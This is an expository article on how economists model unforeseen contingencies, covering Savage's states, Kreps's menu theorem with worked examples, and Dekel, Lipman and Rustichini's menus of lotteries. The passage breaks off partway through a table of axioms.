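# Does valuing flexibility reveal unforeseen contingencies? Kreps's menu model, subjective state spaces and their tests

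## What is an unforeseen contingency, and why look for it in choices between menus?

An unforeseen contingency is a possibility that matters for a decision but that the decision-maker does not think of at the time. When the economist Oliver Hart planned his own house, it did not occur to him that city regulations might forbid a driveway where he wanted it. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) uses this as its first example. Economists are interested in unforeseen contingencies because people seem to design institutions around them. Contracts assign broad rights instead of prescribing an action for every case, and drafters leave constitutions vague on purpose so that later generations can adapt them.

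Such a gap is hard to detect from outside, because nobody can list the things she has not thought of, and an interviewer who names one for her closes the gap. The economist David Kreps proposed looking at behaviour instead, particularly at how much people want to keep their options open. Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini later sharpened his proposal. The reason for this indirect approach is easier to see if we start with the theory that leaves no room for such gaps.

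### Savage's complete list of states

The statistician Leonard Savage published the standard theory of choice under uncertainty in 1954. A *state* is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant. A *consequence* is anything that may happen to the person. An *act* attaches one consequence to every state, so choosing an act is like choosing a column in a table whose rows are the states. In Savage's example, a cook making an omelette has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth egg that may be rotten. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. With two states and three acts, the table has six entries, ranging from a six-egg omelette to no omelette and five good eggs wasted.

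Savage proved that if an agent's ranking of acts obeys certain axioms, then there is a probability μ for each state and a utility *u* for each consequence such that the agent likes act *f* at least as much as act *g* exactly when

Σ μ(ω) *u*(*f*(ω)) ≥ Σ μ(ω) *u*(*g*(ω)),

where both sums run over all states ω. (This is the version for finitely many states; Savage's own axioms require infinitely many.) The probabilities and utilities come out of the agent's choices. The list of states does not: the modeller puts it in at the start, and the agent must know exactly what each act would bring in each state.

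In Savage's example, a cook does not know whether one rotten egg would spoil a six-egg omelette. Savage suggested that she split each state in two, one in which a rotten egg spoils the omelette and one in which it does not. She can do this for any doubt she can put into words, but not for a possibility she has never thought of. Savage knew that nobody can plan a whole life, or even a picnic, by listing everything that might happen. He thought people work with "small worlds", coarse descriptions that they treat as complete.

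### Rain, revolution and a missing number

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies*, a survey of the field, show what can go wrong in a small world. An agent has some money and can buy an umbrella, save, or invest in Haiti. It may or may not rain, and there may or may not be a revolution in Haiti. The payoffs are these:

| State | Invest in Haiti | Save | Buy umbrella |
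|---|---|---|---|
| Rain and a revolution | −100 | 0 | 5 |
| Rain but no revolution | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Dry, with a revolution | −100 | 8 | 6 |
| Dry, without a revolution | 10 | 8 | 6 |

Now suppose the agent thinks only about whether it rains, so its table has two rows. The true table determines the payoffs for the umbrella and the savings, because these depend only on the weather. The payoff from investing also depends on something else, so the true table does not determine which number to enter for it, though the agent's table must contain one.

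The agent may fill the blank with a default. Salvatore Modica, Rustichini and Jean-Marc Tallon suggested that someone who never thinks about revolutions implicitly assumes there won't be one, and so writes 10 in both rows. Investing then beats every other option whether or not it rains. But if we treat the payoffs as utilities, an agent that saw all four rows and gave revolution a probability *p* would value the investment at 10 − 110*p*. The umbrella always yields at least 5, so even a modest risk of revolution, anything above 1/22 or about 4.5 percent, would lead this agent to refuse to invest.

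In Paolo Ghirardato's model, the agent instead sees a set of possible payoffs in each row, here −100 and 10, and weighs the worst against the best according to its pessimism. This seems closer to how a person who suspects that something is missing would reason. But the modeller has to know in advance which set the agent has in mind, and Ghirardato noted that he had no way to recover it from the agent's choices.

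### What counts as unforeseen

An agent that writes 10 in both rows looks much like one that has considered a revolution and given it probability zero, and in some settings the two behave identically. Dekel and colleagues still distinguish them in the survey, where they call a contingency unforeseen if an uninformative remark about it can change the decision. Suppose someone tells the agent that there might or might not be a revolution in Haiti. The remark is true whatever happens, so it carries no information. An agent that had given a revolution probability zero learns nothing and goes on investing, but one that had never thought of it may redraw its table with four rows and buy the umbrella.

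The distinction matters for contracts. Short contracts are appealing partly because the near future is easier to anticipate than the distant future. If the parties gave distant events probability zero, they would see no harm in leaving those events out of a contract, and would lose this reason to prefer a short one.

An unforeseen contingency need not be unimaginable. Given enough time, the parties to a contract could usually have thought of the clause they left out. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, similarly define an agent as aware of a possibility if the agent could factor it into the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. This is somewhat loose, because failing to attend to something differs from lacking the concepts to think about it, as Fritz and Lederman (2015) point out in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*. Hart's driveway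 looks like a failure of attention, while a doctor of the 1940s who did not foresee AIDS was perhaps nearer to lacking the concept.

Unawareness also differs from ambiguity. According to Schipper's *Unawareness* (2014), an agent facing ambiguity can conceive of all the relevant contingencies but has trouble assigning probabilities to them, while an unaware agent cannot conceive of them all. Many unconsidered possibilities are harmless. A commuter choosing a route need not think about ambulance traffic or likely construction sites, so long as she has a good estimate of how long each route takes.

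### Three kinds of agent

So far the unaware agent has been oblivious, but most people know that they can't think of everything. Piermont (2017), in *Introspective Unawareness and Observable Choice*, illustrates the difference with Hal, who will buy a smartphone in six months, when three models, *x*, *y* and *z*, will be on sale.

If Hal has heard of all three phones, he is fully aware. He may still be uncertain about what they will cost or how well they will work, which gives him a reason to put off choosing. If he has never heard of *z* and does not suspect that he might be missing anything, he is naively unaware. He might still wait to see the prices of *x* and *y*, but not to see whether he discovers a better phone, because that possibility never occurs to him. If he has never heard of *z* but knows that phones come out that he hasn't heard of, he is aware of his own unawareness, which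 Piermont calls introspective unawareness. He then wants to wait in case something better than both *x* and *y* turns up, though he can't say what it would be.

Likewise, a fully aware investor sees all four rows, while a naively unaware one sees two and trusts them. An investor who is aware of being unaware sees the same two rows but distrusts the number they have written under "invest". This investor also does not treat what they have missed as having probability zero, and Kochov (2018), in *A behavioral definition of unforeseen contingencies*, includes this condition in his definition of an unforeseen event.

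Only an agent that is aware of its unawareness can act on the incompleteness of its own list, so only that agent's behaviour might reveal unforeseen contingencies. But Hal's wish to wait is not enough to reveal them, because a fully aware Hal would also want to wait, for ordinary reasons of price and quality.

### Why not model the agent's mind directly?

The obvious alternative is to add unawareness to the usual formal model of knowledge, which has a set of states and specifies, for each event, the states in which the agent knows that the event has occurred. In their paper on state-space models, Dekel and colleagues also specified the states in which the agent is unaware of the event, and imposed three weak conditions. First, an agent unaware of an event does not know that it has occurred, and does not know that it doesn't know. Second, the agent never knows that it is unaware of that particular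 event, though it may know that it is unaware of something. Third, it is unaware of its own unawareness of the event. Under these conditions, an agent that knows every tautology (every statement true in all states) cannot be unaware of anything. If we drop that requirement and assume only that the agent knows whatever follows from each thing it knows, then an agent unaware of even one event knows nothing. The intuition is that the model uses the same states as both the analyst's and the agent's descriptions of how the world might be, yet an agent that has overlooked something ought to have poorer descriptions than the analyst.

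The title of that paper is stronger than the theorem. Fritz and Lederman object that the proof needs the conditions to hold at every state, including states that the analyst includes only to describe what the agent has in mind. They construct a three-state model in which the conditions hold at the one state that represents the actual situation, and the agent is unaware of something at that state. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, instead challenges the premise about tautologies. Other researchers accepted the result and built richer models. Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper, for example, replaced the single set of states with a family of sets, some with a poorer vocabulary than others. Even so, Hammond (2026) remarks that economists still typically model unforeseen contingencies by reference to a universal state space.

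Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini saw two ways forward. One was to keep the agent's descriptions formally separate from the analyst's. The other was to stop trying to describe the agent's thinking and ask instead what view of the world would account for its choices. Kreps had taken the second approach years before they proved their theorem, and the theorem made it look more attractive.

### Menus and "as if"

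Economists say that an agent acts *as if* it had certain beliefs when a formula containing those beliefs, called a representation, ranks the options exactly as the agent does. Savage's theorem is the standard example. If a gambler's bets obey his axioms, a formula that multiplies probabilities by utilities predicts them correctly, even if she does no such calculation and has never heard of either concept.

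One way to do the same for the list of states is to define a state by how each act turns out, since the investor doesn't care about Haitian politics as such. Each state is then a list of three payoffs, one for the umbrella, one for saving and one for investing. These states cover every possible outcome of the decision, whether or not the agent can name its cause. The economist Peter Fishburn suggested a construction of this kind. But Savage's theorem would then require the agent to rank every function from triples of numbers to numbers, even though the choice is among only three acts. Dekel and colleagues complain in the survey that most of these functions are artificial objects that nobody could ever offer to anyone, so no observation could test the theory.

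Menus avoid this problem because people do choose between them. A menu is a set of options from which the agent will later choose one. In *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (2001), Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini give the example of an agent who decides now on the menu for a dinner several months away. At the first stage, the agent picks a menu. It may then learn things that the modeller does not describe before picking a dish from that menu at the second stage. The modeller needs to know only which dishes exist and how the agent ranks the menus today.

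If the agent is certain that it will prefer fish to steak on the night, a menu with both is worth the same to it as a menu with fish alone, since it won't eat the steak. Likewise, if it is certain that it will prefer steak, adding fish to the menu makes it no better off. So an agent that cares only about what it will eat, and that strictly prefers having both options to having either one alone, cannot be certain which it will want. The modeller can infer this uncertainty from the agent's ranking of menus, without supplying a list of states.

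Tjalling Koopmans had worked on a model like this in the early 1960s, partly with unforeseen contingencies in mind. His *On Flexibility of Future Preference* appeared as a discussion paper in December 1962 and in print in 1964. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, proved that an agent whose ranking of menus meets some weak conditions acts as if it were uncertain about its future tastes.

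Kreps proposed the bolder interpretation in *Static Choice in the Presence of Unforeseen Contingencies* (1992). He asked what behaviour would reflect "a self-aware inability to predict all future contingencies", and answered that we should look at how much flexibility the agent wants to preserve. The investor that foresees only rain and no rain, but suspects its list is incomplete, could instruct its bank today to invest whether or not it rains. It would still rather leave the decision open until it knows more. Kreps reasoned that if it believed rain and no rain were the only possibilities, it would gain nothing by waiting. The particular options it wants to keep are also informative. If adding an option to a menu makes no difference to the agent, it acts as if there were no circumstance, foreseen or not, in which that option would be better than everything already on the menu.

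## What did Kreps prove about agents who prefer larger menus?

In his 1979 paper, Kreps described a person who chooses as if "uncertain about future tastes", a more ordinary idea than unforeseen contingencies. His theorem is short enough to follow in full using an example with three dishes.

### Three axioms about menus

There is a finite set *B* of options, and the agent ranks all the nonempty menus that consist of options from *B*. Three dishes make seven menus, and ten dishes make 1,023. Kreps imposed three axioms on the ranking:

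1. The ranking is complete and transitive: the agent can compare any two menus, and if it likes *x* at least as much as *y* and *y* at least as much as *z*, it likes *x* at least as much as *z*.
2. Monotonicity: a menu is at least as good as any menu contained in it.
3. Ordinal submodularity: if adding *x*′ to *x* brings no gain, then adding *x*′ to any menu that contains *x* brings no gain either.

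Ordinal submodularity means that if an agent is indifferent between a menu *x* and *x* ∪ *x*′, the menu that combines the options in *x* and *x*′, then the agent is also indifferent between *x* ∪ *x*″ and *x* ∪ *x*″ ∪ *x*′ for every menu *x*″.

Monotonicity fails for a dieter who would rather book a restaurant that serves no dessert. To illustrate ordinal submodularity, suppose a diner gains nothing when a restaurant that serves fish adds chicken. Presumably she doesn't expect to want chicken more than fish on any evening. If so, she also shouldn't care whether a restaurant that serves both fish and steak adds chicken, since the steak only gives her another alternative to chicken.

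### The theorem, with dinner

Kreps proved that a ranking satisfies these axioms if and only if there are a finite set *S* of states and a utility *U*(*b*, *s*) for each option *b* in each state *s* such that the formula

*V*(*x*) = Σ max *U*(*b*, *s*)

ranks menus exactly as the agent does. The sum runs over the states *s*, and in each state the maximum runs over the options *b* on the menu *x*.

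We can read the formula as describing an agent that chooses a menu, later learns the state and therefore what it wants, and then takes the best item available. The value of the menu today is the sum of those best utilities across the states. Dividing by the number of states gives an average, so we can also picture an agent that thinks all the states equally likely. But the theorem does not establish that the agent holds those beliefs, because an agent that thinks one state twice as probable as another ranks menus the same way as an agent that thinks them equally probable but whose utilities are twice as large in the first.

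Suppose a diner acts as if she has two possible future tastes:

| Dish | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fish | 4 | 2 |
| Steak | 1 | 3 |
| Chicken | 3 | 2 |

A menu with only fish is worth 4 + 2 = 6 to her, one with only chicken 3 + 2 = 5, and one with only steak 1 + 3 = 4. Fish and steak together are worth 4 + 3 = 7, more than either alone, because she would order fish in state 1 and steak in state 2. Adding chicken to {fish} gains her nothing, because fish is at least as good in both states. It therefore adds nothing to {fish, steak} either, as ordinal submodularity requires. But adding chicken to {steak} raises the menu's value from 4 to 6, because she much prefers chicken to steak in state 1.

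The same reasoning works for any table. An extra option cannot lower the best utility in any state, which gives monotonicity. If the option leaves the sum unchanged, it must leave the best utility unchanged in every state, so it cannot improve a longer menu that contains the original one.

Ordinal submodularity excludes some agents that seem sensible. Suppose the diner judges a menu by its worst state instead of by the sum across states, and that steak is worth 5 in state 2 instead of 3. Chicken alone then scores 2, its value in state 2, and adding fish doesn't help because fish is also worth 2 there. Once steak is on the menu, state 2 is no longer the worst state, and adding fish to chicken and steak raises the score from 3 to 4. Fish therefore adds value only when steak is already on the menu, which ordinal submodularity rules out. Dekel and colleagues remark that Kreps's conditions exclude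 this kind of caution, although they think it could be an interesting model.

### An agent that knows what it will want

A diner who is sure of her later preference has a table with a single column. A menu is then worth exactly as much to her as its best dish, so she never strictly prefers a menu with both fish and steak to a menu with only the one she likes better.

Conversely, if an agent never prefers the combination of two menus to the better of the two, then every menu is exactly as good as its best item, and one column is enough. So if an agent satisfies the axioms and strictly prefers having both of two options to having either one alone, its table needs at least two columns that rank the options differently.

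### Building the states from the menus

Kreps constructed the states from the ranking itself, so the modeller does not have to guess these columns. Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique (2022), in *A Mathematical Theory of Classifiers; Representations and Applications*, describe the construction using a closure operator. A menu's closure is the menu plus every option that would not improve it on its own. By ordinal submodularity, options that add nothing one at a time also add nothing together, so the agent is indifferent between a menu and its closure. A menu is closed if it equals its closure, so that any further option would make it strictly better.

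The diner ranks {fish, steak} and the full menu joint first. The menus {fish}, {fish, chicken} and {steak, chicken} tie for second at 6, followed by {chicken} and then {steak}. The closure of {fish} is {fish, chicken}, and the closure of {fish, steak} is the full menu. The closed menus are {steak}, {chicken}, {fish, chicken}, {steak, chicken} and the full menu.

Each closed menu except the full one becomes a state. In that state, dishes on the closed menu are worth zero, and all other dishes are worth the same positive amount. A menu therefore has positive value in a state only if it contains a dish that the closed menu lacks. The closure of a menu is the smallest closed menu that contains it, so the states in which a menu has positive value determine its closure. If two menus have positive value in the same states, they have the same closure, and the agent is indifferent between them. If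 one menu has positive value wherever another does and in at least one more state, its closure is strictly larger, and the agent strictly prefers it.

We still have to choose the positive amounts. One way is to work down the ranking from the top, assigning each level a greater loss than the level above. A menu's loss must equal the sum of the amounts in the states where it fails to score. When we reach a closed menu, we have already fixed the amounts for all the larger closed menus that contain it, because the agent strictly prefers those. We then make the loss at this level large enough to exceed the sum of those amounts, and the difference becomes the amount for the new state.

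For the diner, the full menu loses nothing. We can give {fish, chicken} and {steak, chicken} a loss of 1 each, so the amount in each of their two states is 1. {Chicken} lies inside both and so has already lost 2. If we set its loss at 3, the amount in its own state is 1. {Steak} lies only inside {steak, chicken} and has lost 1 so far, but it ranks below {chicken}, so its loss must exceed 3. If we choose 4, the amount in its own state is 3. The result is a table with four states, here labelled by the closed menus from which they come:

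| Dish | {Fish, chicken} | {Steak, chicken} | {Chicken} | {Steak} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Steak | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Chicken | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

With these numbers, the order of the menus is exactly the one we started with. {fish, steak} and the full menu are each worth 6, the three menus that were tied at 6 are now tied at 5, {chicken} is worth 3 and {steak} is worth 2.

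### Different tastes behind the same ranking

The construction works, but it doesn't recover the diner's original tastes. We began with two and ended with four, only one of which (steak first, with fish and chicken tied) was in the original table. Both tables fit her ranking of menus equally well.

Dekel and colleagues have a starker example in their survey. An agent chooses among menus made up of three options, *c*, *d* and *e*, and simply prefers longer menus to shorter ones. This ranking satisfies all the axioms, and either of these two tables represents it:

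| Option | *s*₁ | *s*₂ | *s*₃ | | *t*₁ | *t*₂ | *t*₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *c* | 1 | 0 | 0 | | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| *d* | 0 | 1 | 0 | | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| *e* | 0 | 0 | 1 | | 1 | 0 | 2 |

With the *s* states, menus of one, two and three items are worth 1, 2 and 3. With the *t* states, they are worth 3, 5 and 6. Both sets of states rank larger menus higher, yet they have no taste in common. An agent with the *s* states expects to want one option and be indifferent between the other two, while an agent with the *t* states never expects a tie. Combining the two tables into one with six states makes the menus worth 4, 7 and 9, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

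This is a serious problem if we want to learn from an agent's choices what it thinks might happen. The same agent here has three states or six, depending on which table the modeller writes down, so we can't use the number of states to judge how unsure it is of the future or how much it worries about contingencies it has not foreseen. Dekel and colleagues list further difficulties in their 2001 paper. We can't work out the probabilities an agent attaches to its states before we know what the states are, and we can't say that two parties to a contract share beliefs about the future if we can't say what either of them believes possible. Savage's theorem, by contrast, derives unique probabilities, which is part of its appeal.

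Uniqueness is not always necessary. Rescaling a utility function for money changes neither the choices it predicts nor economists' usual measure of risk aversion. Kreps characterized all the changes to the state space that don't affect the ranking of menus, but Dekel and colleagues could find no simple or useful way to state what those changes have in common.

Some facts about the states do follow from the ranking. Because chicken adds nothing to {fish}, every table that fits the diner's ranking must rate fish at least as highly as chicken in every state. Because she strictly prefers {fish, steak} to each dish alone, every such table must also contain a state in which steak beats fish and another in which fish beats steak. Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique also show how to calculate the smallest number of states needed to fit a ranking, if the modeller may combine the states' utilities by any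 rule that increases with the utility in each state. The minimum is two for the diner and three for the agent who likes longer menus. This number is a reasonable measure of how complicated the ranking is, but not much of a guide to what the agent has in mind, since the *s* states and the *t* states both reach the minimum of three. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini eventually dealt with the ambiguity by putting lotteries on the menus.

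### Why adding up the states is no restriction

Kreps also considered a more general formula, in which any strictly increasing function may combine the best utilities from the different states. Such a function could let an agent care about the balance between its possible futures, for example, and not only about the total. The general formula covers exactly the same rankings as the sum, so assuming a sum does not restrict the rankings any further.

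Dekel and colleagues give an example. Suppose *c*, *d* and *e* are each worth 2 in a state of their own and 1 in the other two states. The agent multiplies its best utility in *c*'s state by its best utility in *d*'s state, then adds its best utility in *e*'s state. Every single option is worth 3, {*c*, *e*} and {*d*, *e*} are worth 4, {*c*, *d*} is worth 5 and the full menu is worth 6. No rescaling turns this way of combining the states into a sum. But a different table, with ordinary addition, gives the same order:

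| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c* | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| *d* | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| *e* | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Now the single options are worth 7, {*c*, *e*} and {*d*, *e*} are worth 9, {*c*, *d*} is worth 10 and the full menu is worth 11. There are only finitely many menus, and the modeller observes only their order, so the modeller has a lot of room to adjust the numbers until a sum fits. This also means we can't use such choices to find out whether the agent really adds.

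An additive formula exists under much weaker conditions if the modeller may subtract some states as well as add them. A subtracted state is one in which the agent would prefer, in advance, that its later self not get what it wants, such as an evening when a dieter craves cake. Gorno (2011), in *Additive representation for preferences over menus in finite choice settings*, proved that every ranking of the menus from a finite set has an additive representation when subtraction is allowed. Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique reach the same conclusion and give an explicit bound on the number of states, which is at most 14 for three options.

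Showing that an agent acts as if it had some list of future tastes is not very informative, because any complete and transitive ranking of menus will yield one. If the ranking also satisfies monotonicity and ordinal submodularity, the modeller can value each menu by adding up the utility of its best option under each taste, without having to subtract any of these terms, so the agent acts as if getting what it will later want is always good.

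### Contracts that leave room for the unforeseen

The 1979 model does not represent the contingencies the agent foresees. In the 1992 version, which Dekel and colleagues set out in their survey, the agent can describe a finite list of states and writes a contract that attaches a menu to each of them. If state *s* occurs, the agent must choose from the menu *f*(*s*). Contracts range from those that allow only one option in each state, which fix every choice in advance, to those that allow every option in every state. A contract between these extremes might forbid investing if it rains but allow anything in dry weather.

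Under suitable axioms, Kreps showed that the agent ranks contracts by the formula

*V*(*f*) = Σ Σ max *U*(*b*, θ, *s*).

One sum runs over the foreseen states *s*, and the other over a set of subjective states θ derived from the agent's ranking. The maximum runs over the options *b* that the contract allows in *s*. In effect, the agent splits each state it can describe into finer ones, as Savage's cook did when she wondered whether one rotten egg would spoil the omelette. Unlike the cook, this agent can distinguish the finer states only by how well each option would turn out.

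Take the investor who foresees only rain or dry weather and has never thought of a revolution in Haiti. Suppose that it nevertheless acts as if investing there might go well or badly, for whatever reason:

| Option | Rain, goes well | Rain, goes badly | Dry, goes well | Dry, goes badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invest in Haiti | 10 | −100 | 10 | −100 |
| Save | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Buy umbrella | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

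If the investor must settle everything today, its best plan is to buy the umbrella if it rains and save if it doesn't, which is worth 5 + 5 + 8 + 8 = 26. A contract that leaves all three options open is worth 10 + 5 + 10 + 8 = 33. The extra 7 comes from being able to invest when investing would go well.

These are the payoffs from the full four-state table, in which a revolution explained the loss. The investor has reconstructed that table without the word "revolution". The example is convenient in this way, since an agent that has overlooked something may easily get the payoffs wrong too.

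Kreps pointed out that an investor who thought only the weather mattered would have one column for rain and one for dry weather, and would gain nothing from the open contract. Contracts strengthen his argument because the agent can make them depend on anything it can describe, so any flexibility it still wants must be for something it can't describe. The argument holds only if the list of foreseen states includes everything relevant that the agent can describe, and the modeller who draws up the list may not know whether it does.

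If the agent can describe only one state, "something happens", a contract is just a menu and the formula reduces to the one from 1979. The two papers therefore use the same mathematics, and the subjective states are no easier to identify in the later one. Kreps changed the interpretation of the columns from tastes that the agent might turn out to have, in 1979, to events that it had failed to list, in 1992. Nehring (1999), in *Preference for Flexibility in a Savage Framework*, also studied acts that attach a menu to each state, and likewise took uncertainty about future preferences to reflect unforeseen contingencies that the agent anticipates. He also found a simpler proof of the 1979 theorem.

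It is slightly odd to represent an agent that can't think of everything as one with a complete list of possible payoffs. Dekel and colleagues discuss this and remain agnostic. The investor may really think "this could go badly, though I don't know why", in which case it foresees every payoff and arguably nothing it cares about is unforeseen. Or it may have no list of payoffs and only act as if it did.

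The choice between these readings matters for contract theory. Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore had explained why contracts are incomplete by supposing that both parties can observe certain facts but cannot prove them to a court. A contract then cannot depend on those facts and can only settle who gets to decide. In their survey, Dekel and colleagues noticed that the subjective states in Kreps's model play the same role as these facts, because the parties cannot write a contract about something they cannot describe. This suggested that unforeseen contingencies might provide a foundation for the earlier theory.

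But Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole had shown that facts nobody can prove need not limit a contract, since the parties can agree in advance on a procedure that gives each of them a reason to tell the court the truth. To set it up, they must correctly anticipate all the payoffs that might matter. An investor that has a list of payoffs in mind could perhaps do this, but according to Dekel and colleagues, one that only acts as if it had a list apparently could not.

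## How do menus of lotteries pin down the subjective states?

Kreps's agent ranks menus of definite options, and very different lists of future tastes can explain the same ranking. In their 2001 paper, Dekel and colleagues removed this ambiguity by letting menus contain lotteries, such as an even chance of fish or steak, and by requiring every taste on the agent's list to be an expected-utility preference. Such a preference values a lottery at the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities.

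Lotteries help because they show how strongly a taste favours one option over another. Suppose two diners both like fish best and chicken least, but the first likes steak nearly as much as fish and the second likes it barely more than chicken. The first would choose steak over an even chance of fish or chicken, while the second would choose the gamble. If each is sure of her taste, they rank every menu of ordinary dishes in the same order, so Kreps's menus cannot distinguish them.

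Dekel and colleagues admit that menus of lotteries are artificial when the options are foods. But they argue that an ordinary dish is already something like a lottery, since a diner cares about its spices, texture and temperature and can't be sure of them when she books a table. Lotteries are also easy to imagine and create, unlike most of the acts that an agent would have to rank in Fishburn's construction.

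### Telling the two tables apart

In the earlier example, an agent that always prefers longer menus of *c*, *d* and *e* might have either of two tables. With the *s* states, each option is worth 1 in a state of its own and 0 elsewhere. With the *t* states, *c* is worth 2, 1 and 0, *d* is worth 0, 2 and 1, and *e* is worth 1, 0 and 2. If we treat these numbers as expected utilities, we can extend both tables to lotteries:

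| Item | *s*₁ | *s*₂ | *s*₃ | | *t*₁ | *t*₂ | *t*₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *c* | 1 | 0 | 0 | | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Half *d*, half *e* | 0 | ½ | ½ | | ½ | 1 | 1½ |
| Half *c*, half *d* | ½ | ½ | 0 | | 1 | 1½ | ½ |

A menu with only the first two items is worth 2 under the *s* states, where its best utilities are 1, ½ and ½, and 4½ under the *t* states, where they are 2, 1 and 1½. Adding the even chance of *c* or *d* leaves the value at 2 under the *s* states, because this lottery does not beat the other items in any of them. In *t*₂, however, the lottery is worth 1½ and the better of the other two items is worth only 1, so the menu's value under the *t* states rises to 5. An agent with the *t* states therefore wants the extra lottery, while an agent with the *s* states is indifferent to it.

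We can also find an addition that only the *s* states make valuable. Consider three lotteries with these probabilities:

| Lottery | *c* | *d* | *e* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *L*₁ | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| *L*₂ | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| *L*₃ | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |

Under the *s* states, {*L*₂, *L*₃} is worth 1/3 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 4/3, and adding *L*₁ raises this to 3/2 because *L*₁ offers the best chance of *c*. Under the *t* states, each lottery is worth 7/6 in two states and 2/3 in the third. At least one of *L*₂ and *L*₃ is worth 7/6 in every state, so *L*₁ adds nothing. An agent with all six states would gain from both additions. The three agents rank the menus of plain options identically, but we can tell them apart by which of these two lottery additions they value.

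### Cutting out a menu with indifference lines

The uniqueness proof generalizes this example. A lottery over three prizes is a point in a triangle whose corners are the prizes, and the indifference lines of an expected-utility taste are straight and parallel. *L*₁, *L*₂ and *L*₃ are the corners of a smaller triangle, and each of its sides lies on an indifference line of one of the *t* tastes.

Suppose someone proposes two lists for the same agent, one with the three *t* tastes and one with *s*₁ as well, and both lists add up the best utilities. Take the whole small triangle as a menu, and cut off the corner at *L*₁ along a line on which the probability of *c* is constant, which is an indifference line of *s*₁. The remaining shape still touches all three *t* lines, so putting the corner back benefits no *t* taste, and the shorter list implies that the agent is indifferent between the two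 menus. But *s*₁ gains, because the corner contains the lotteries with the highest chance of *c*. The longer list therefore implies that the agent strictly prefers the larger menu, so the two lists cannot describe the same ranking.

Dekel and colleagues use the same construction for any two finite lists. They draw one indifference line for each taste on either list and form a menu of the lotteries on or below every line. Because the lines are straight, they can always be placed so that each forms part of the menu's boundary. Dekel and colleagues then remove the line of a taste that appears on only one list. This enlarges the menu but improves the best available lottery only for that taste.

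An agent need not add up its utilities, so it might ignore this gain. Dekel and colleagues therefore require every state to be *relevant*, which means there must be two menus that give the same best utility in every other state, yet the agent prefers one to the other. They show that essentially every such comparison can take the form of the two menus in the construction. An agent that ignored the gain there would therefore ignore it in all such comparisons, and the state would not be relevant.

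If one finite list of relevant expected-utility tastes fits an agent's ranking of menus, no other such list does. Infinite lists that fit the same ranking can differ only in tastes that other tastes on the list approximate arbitrarily closely. The way the agent combines the highest utilities a menu offers in each state is also unique, apart from trivial changes such as renumbering the states or doubling the utilities in one state and halving them again before combining.

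### The axioms

Dekel and colleagues used these conditions, though not all at once:

1. Weak order: the ranking of menus is complete and transitive, as in Kreps's model.
2. Continuity: if the agent strictly prefers *x* to *y*, small enough changes to either menu do not affect this preference. Two menus are close if every lottery on each has a near neighbour on the other.
3. Nontriviality: the agent strictly prefers some menu to some other menu.
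4. Indifference to randomization: a menu *x* is exactly as good as conv(*x*), the menu of all the lotteries that the agent could create by randomizing over the items in *x*.
5. Independence: if the agent strictly prefers *x* to *y*, then it strictly prefers λ*x* + (1 − λ)*z* to λ*y* + (1 − λ)*z*, for every menu *z* and every λ above 0 and up to 1.
6. Monotonicity, as in Kreps's model.

In the fifth axiom, λ*x* + (1 − λ)*z* is the menu we get by mixing each item in *x* with each item in *z*, with probabilities λ and 1 − λ.

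Indifference to randomization is a mild condition. A diner with expected-utility preferences never likes a coin flip between two dishes more than the dish she likes better. If she is sure that her taste on the night will be of this kind, even if she doesn't know which taste it will be, she gains nothing from adding the coin flip to a menu that already offers both dishes.

Independence is a stronger requirement. Suppose a diner prefers {fish, steak} to {fish}, and we mix each menu half and half with {chicken}. Imagine that the restaurant tosses a coin now and gives her the menu she chose if it lands heads, or {chicken} if it lands tails. The coin gives her no reason to change her preference, since her choice makes no difference if it lands tails.

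With the mixed menu, however, the diner chooses between "half fish, half chicken" and "half steak, half chicken" before the restaurant tosses the coin. Dekel and colleagues argue that a rational diner should be indifferent between the two arrangements. If her later taste obeys expected utility, she will pick the fish lottery in exactly the circumstances in which she would have picked fish, so both arrangements give her the same chances of the same dishes. She doesn't need to know what those circumstances are, as long as she doesn't care when the coin is tossed. Epstein, Marinacci and Seo (2007), in *Coarse contingencies and ambiguity*, deny that an agent who knows its view of the future is incomplete should be indifferent to this timing.

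Independence implies indifference to randomization. Dekel, Lipman and colleagues (2007) give a short proof in *Supplement to "Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space"*. Suppose an agent strictly preferred conv(*x*) to *x*. By independence, it would still have this preference if we mixed both menus with conv(*x*). But when the weight on *x* is at most 1/*K*, where *K* is the number of prizes, both mixtures equal conv(*x*), so the agent would have to strictly prefer a menu to itself. The same argument rules out a strict preference for *x*.

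### Three ways to combine the states

All of the representations have the form

*V*(*x*) = *u*(the best utility that *x* offers in each state).

The function *u*, which Dekel and colleagues call the *aggregator*, turns the list of best utilities into a single value for the menu. The weak representation allows almost any aggregator, the ordinal representation requires one that strictly increases with the utility in every state, and the additive representation requires a weighted sum:

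*V*(*x*) = ∫ sup *U*(β, *s*) μ(d*s*).

Here β runs over the lotteries in *x*, and μ gives the weights of the states. The supremum (sup) replaces Kreps's maximum because a menu may now contain infinitely many lotteries and have no best one. With finitely many states, the integral is the sum of each state's best utility times its weight.

An agent's ranking has one of these representations if and only if it satisfies weak order, continuity, nontriviality and the further axioms in this table:

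| Representation | Aggregator | Further axioms |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Any that keeps *V* continuous and every state relevant | Indifference to randomization |
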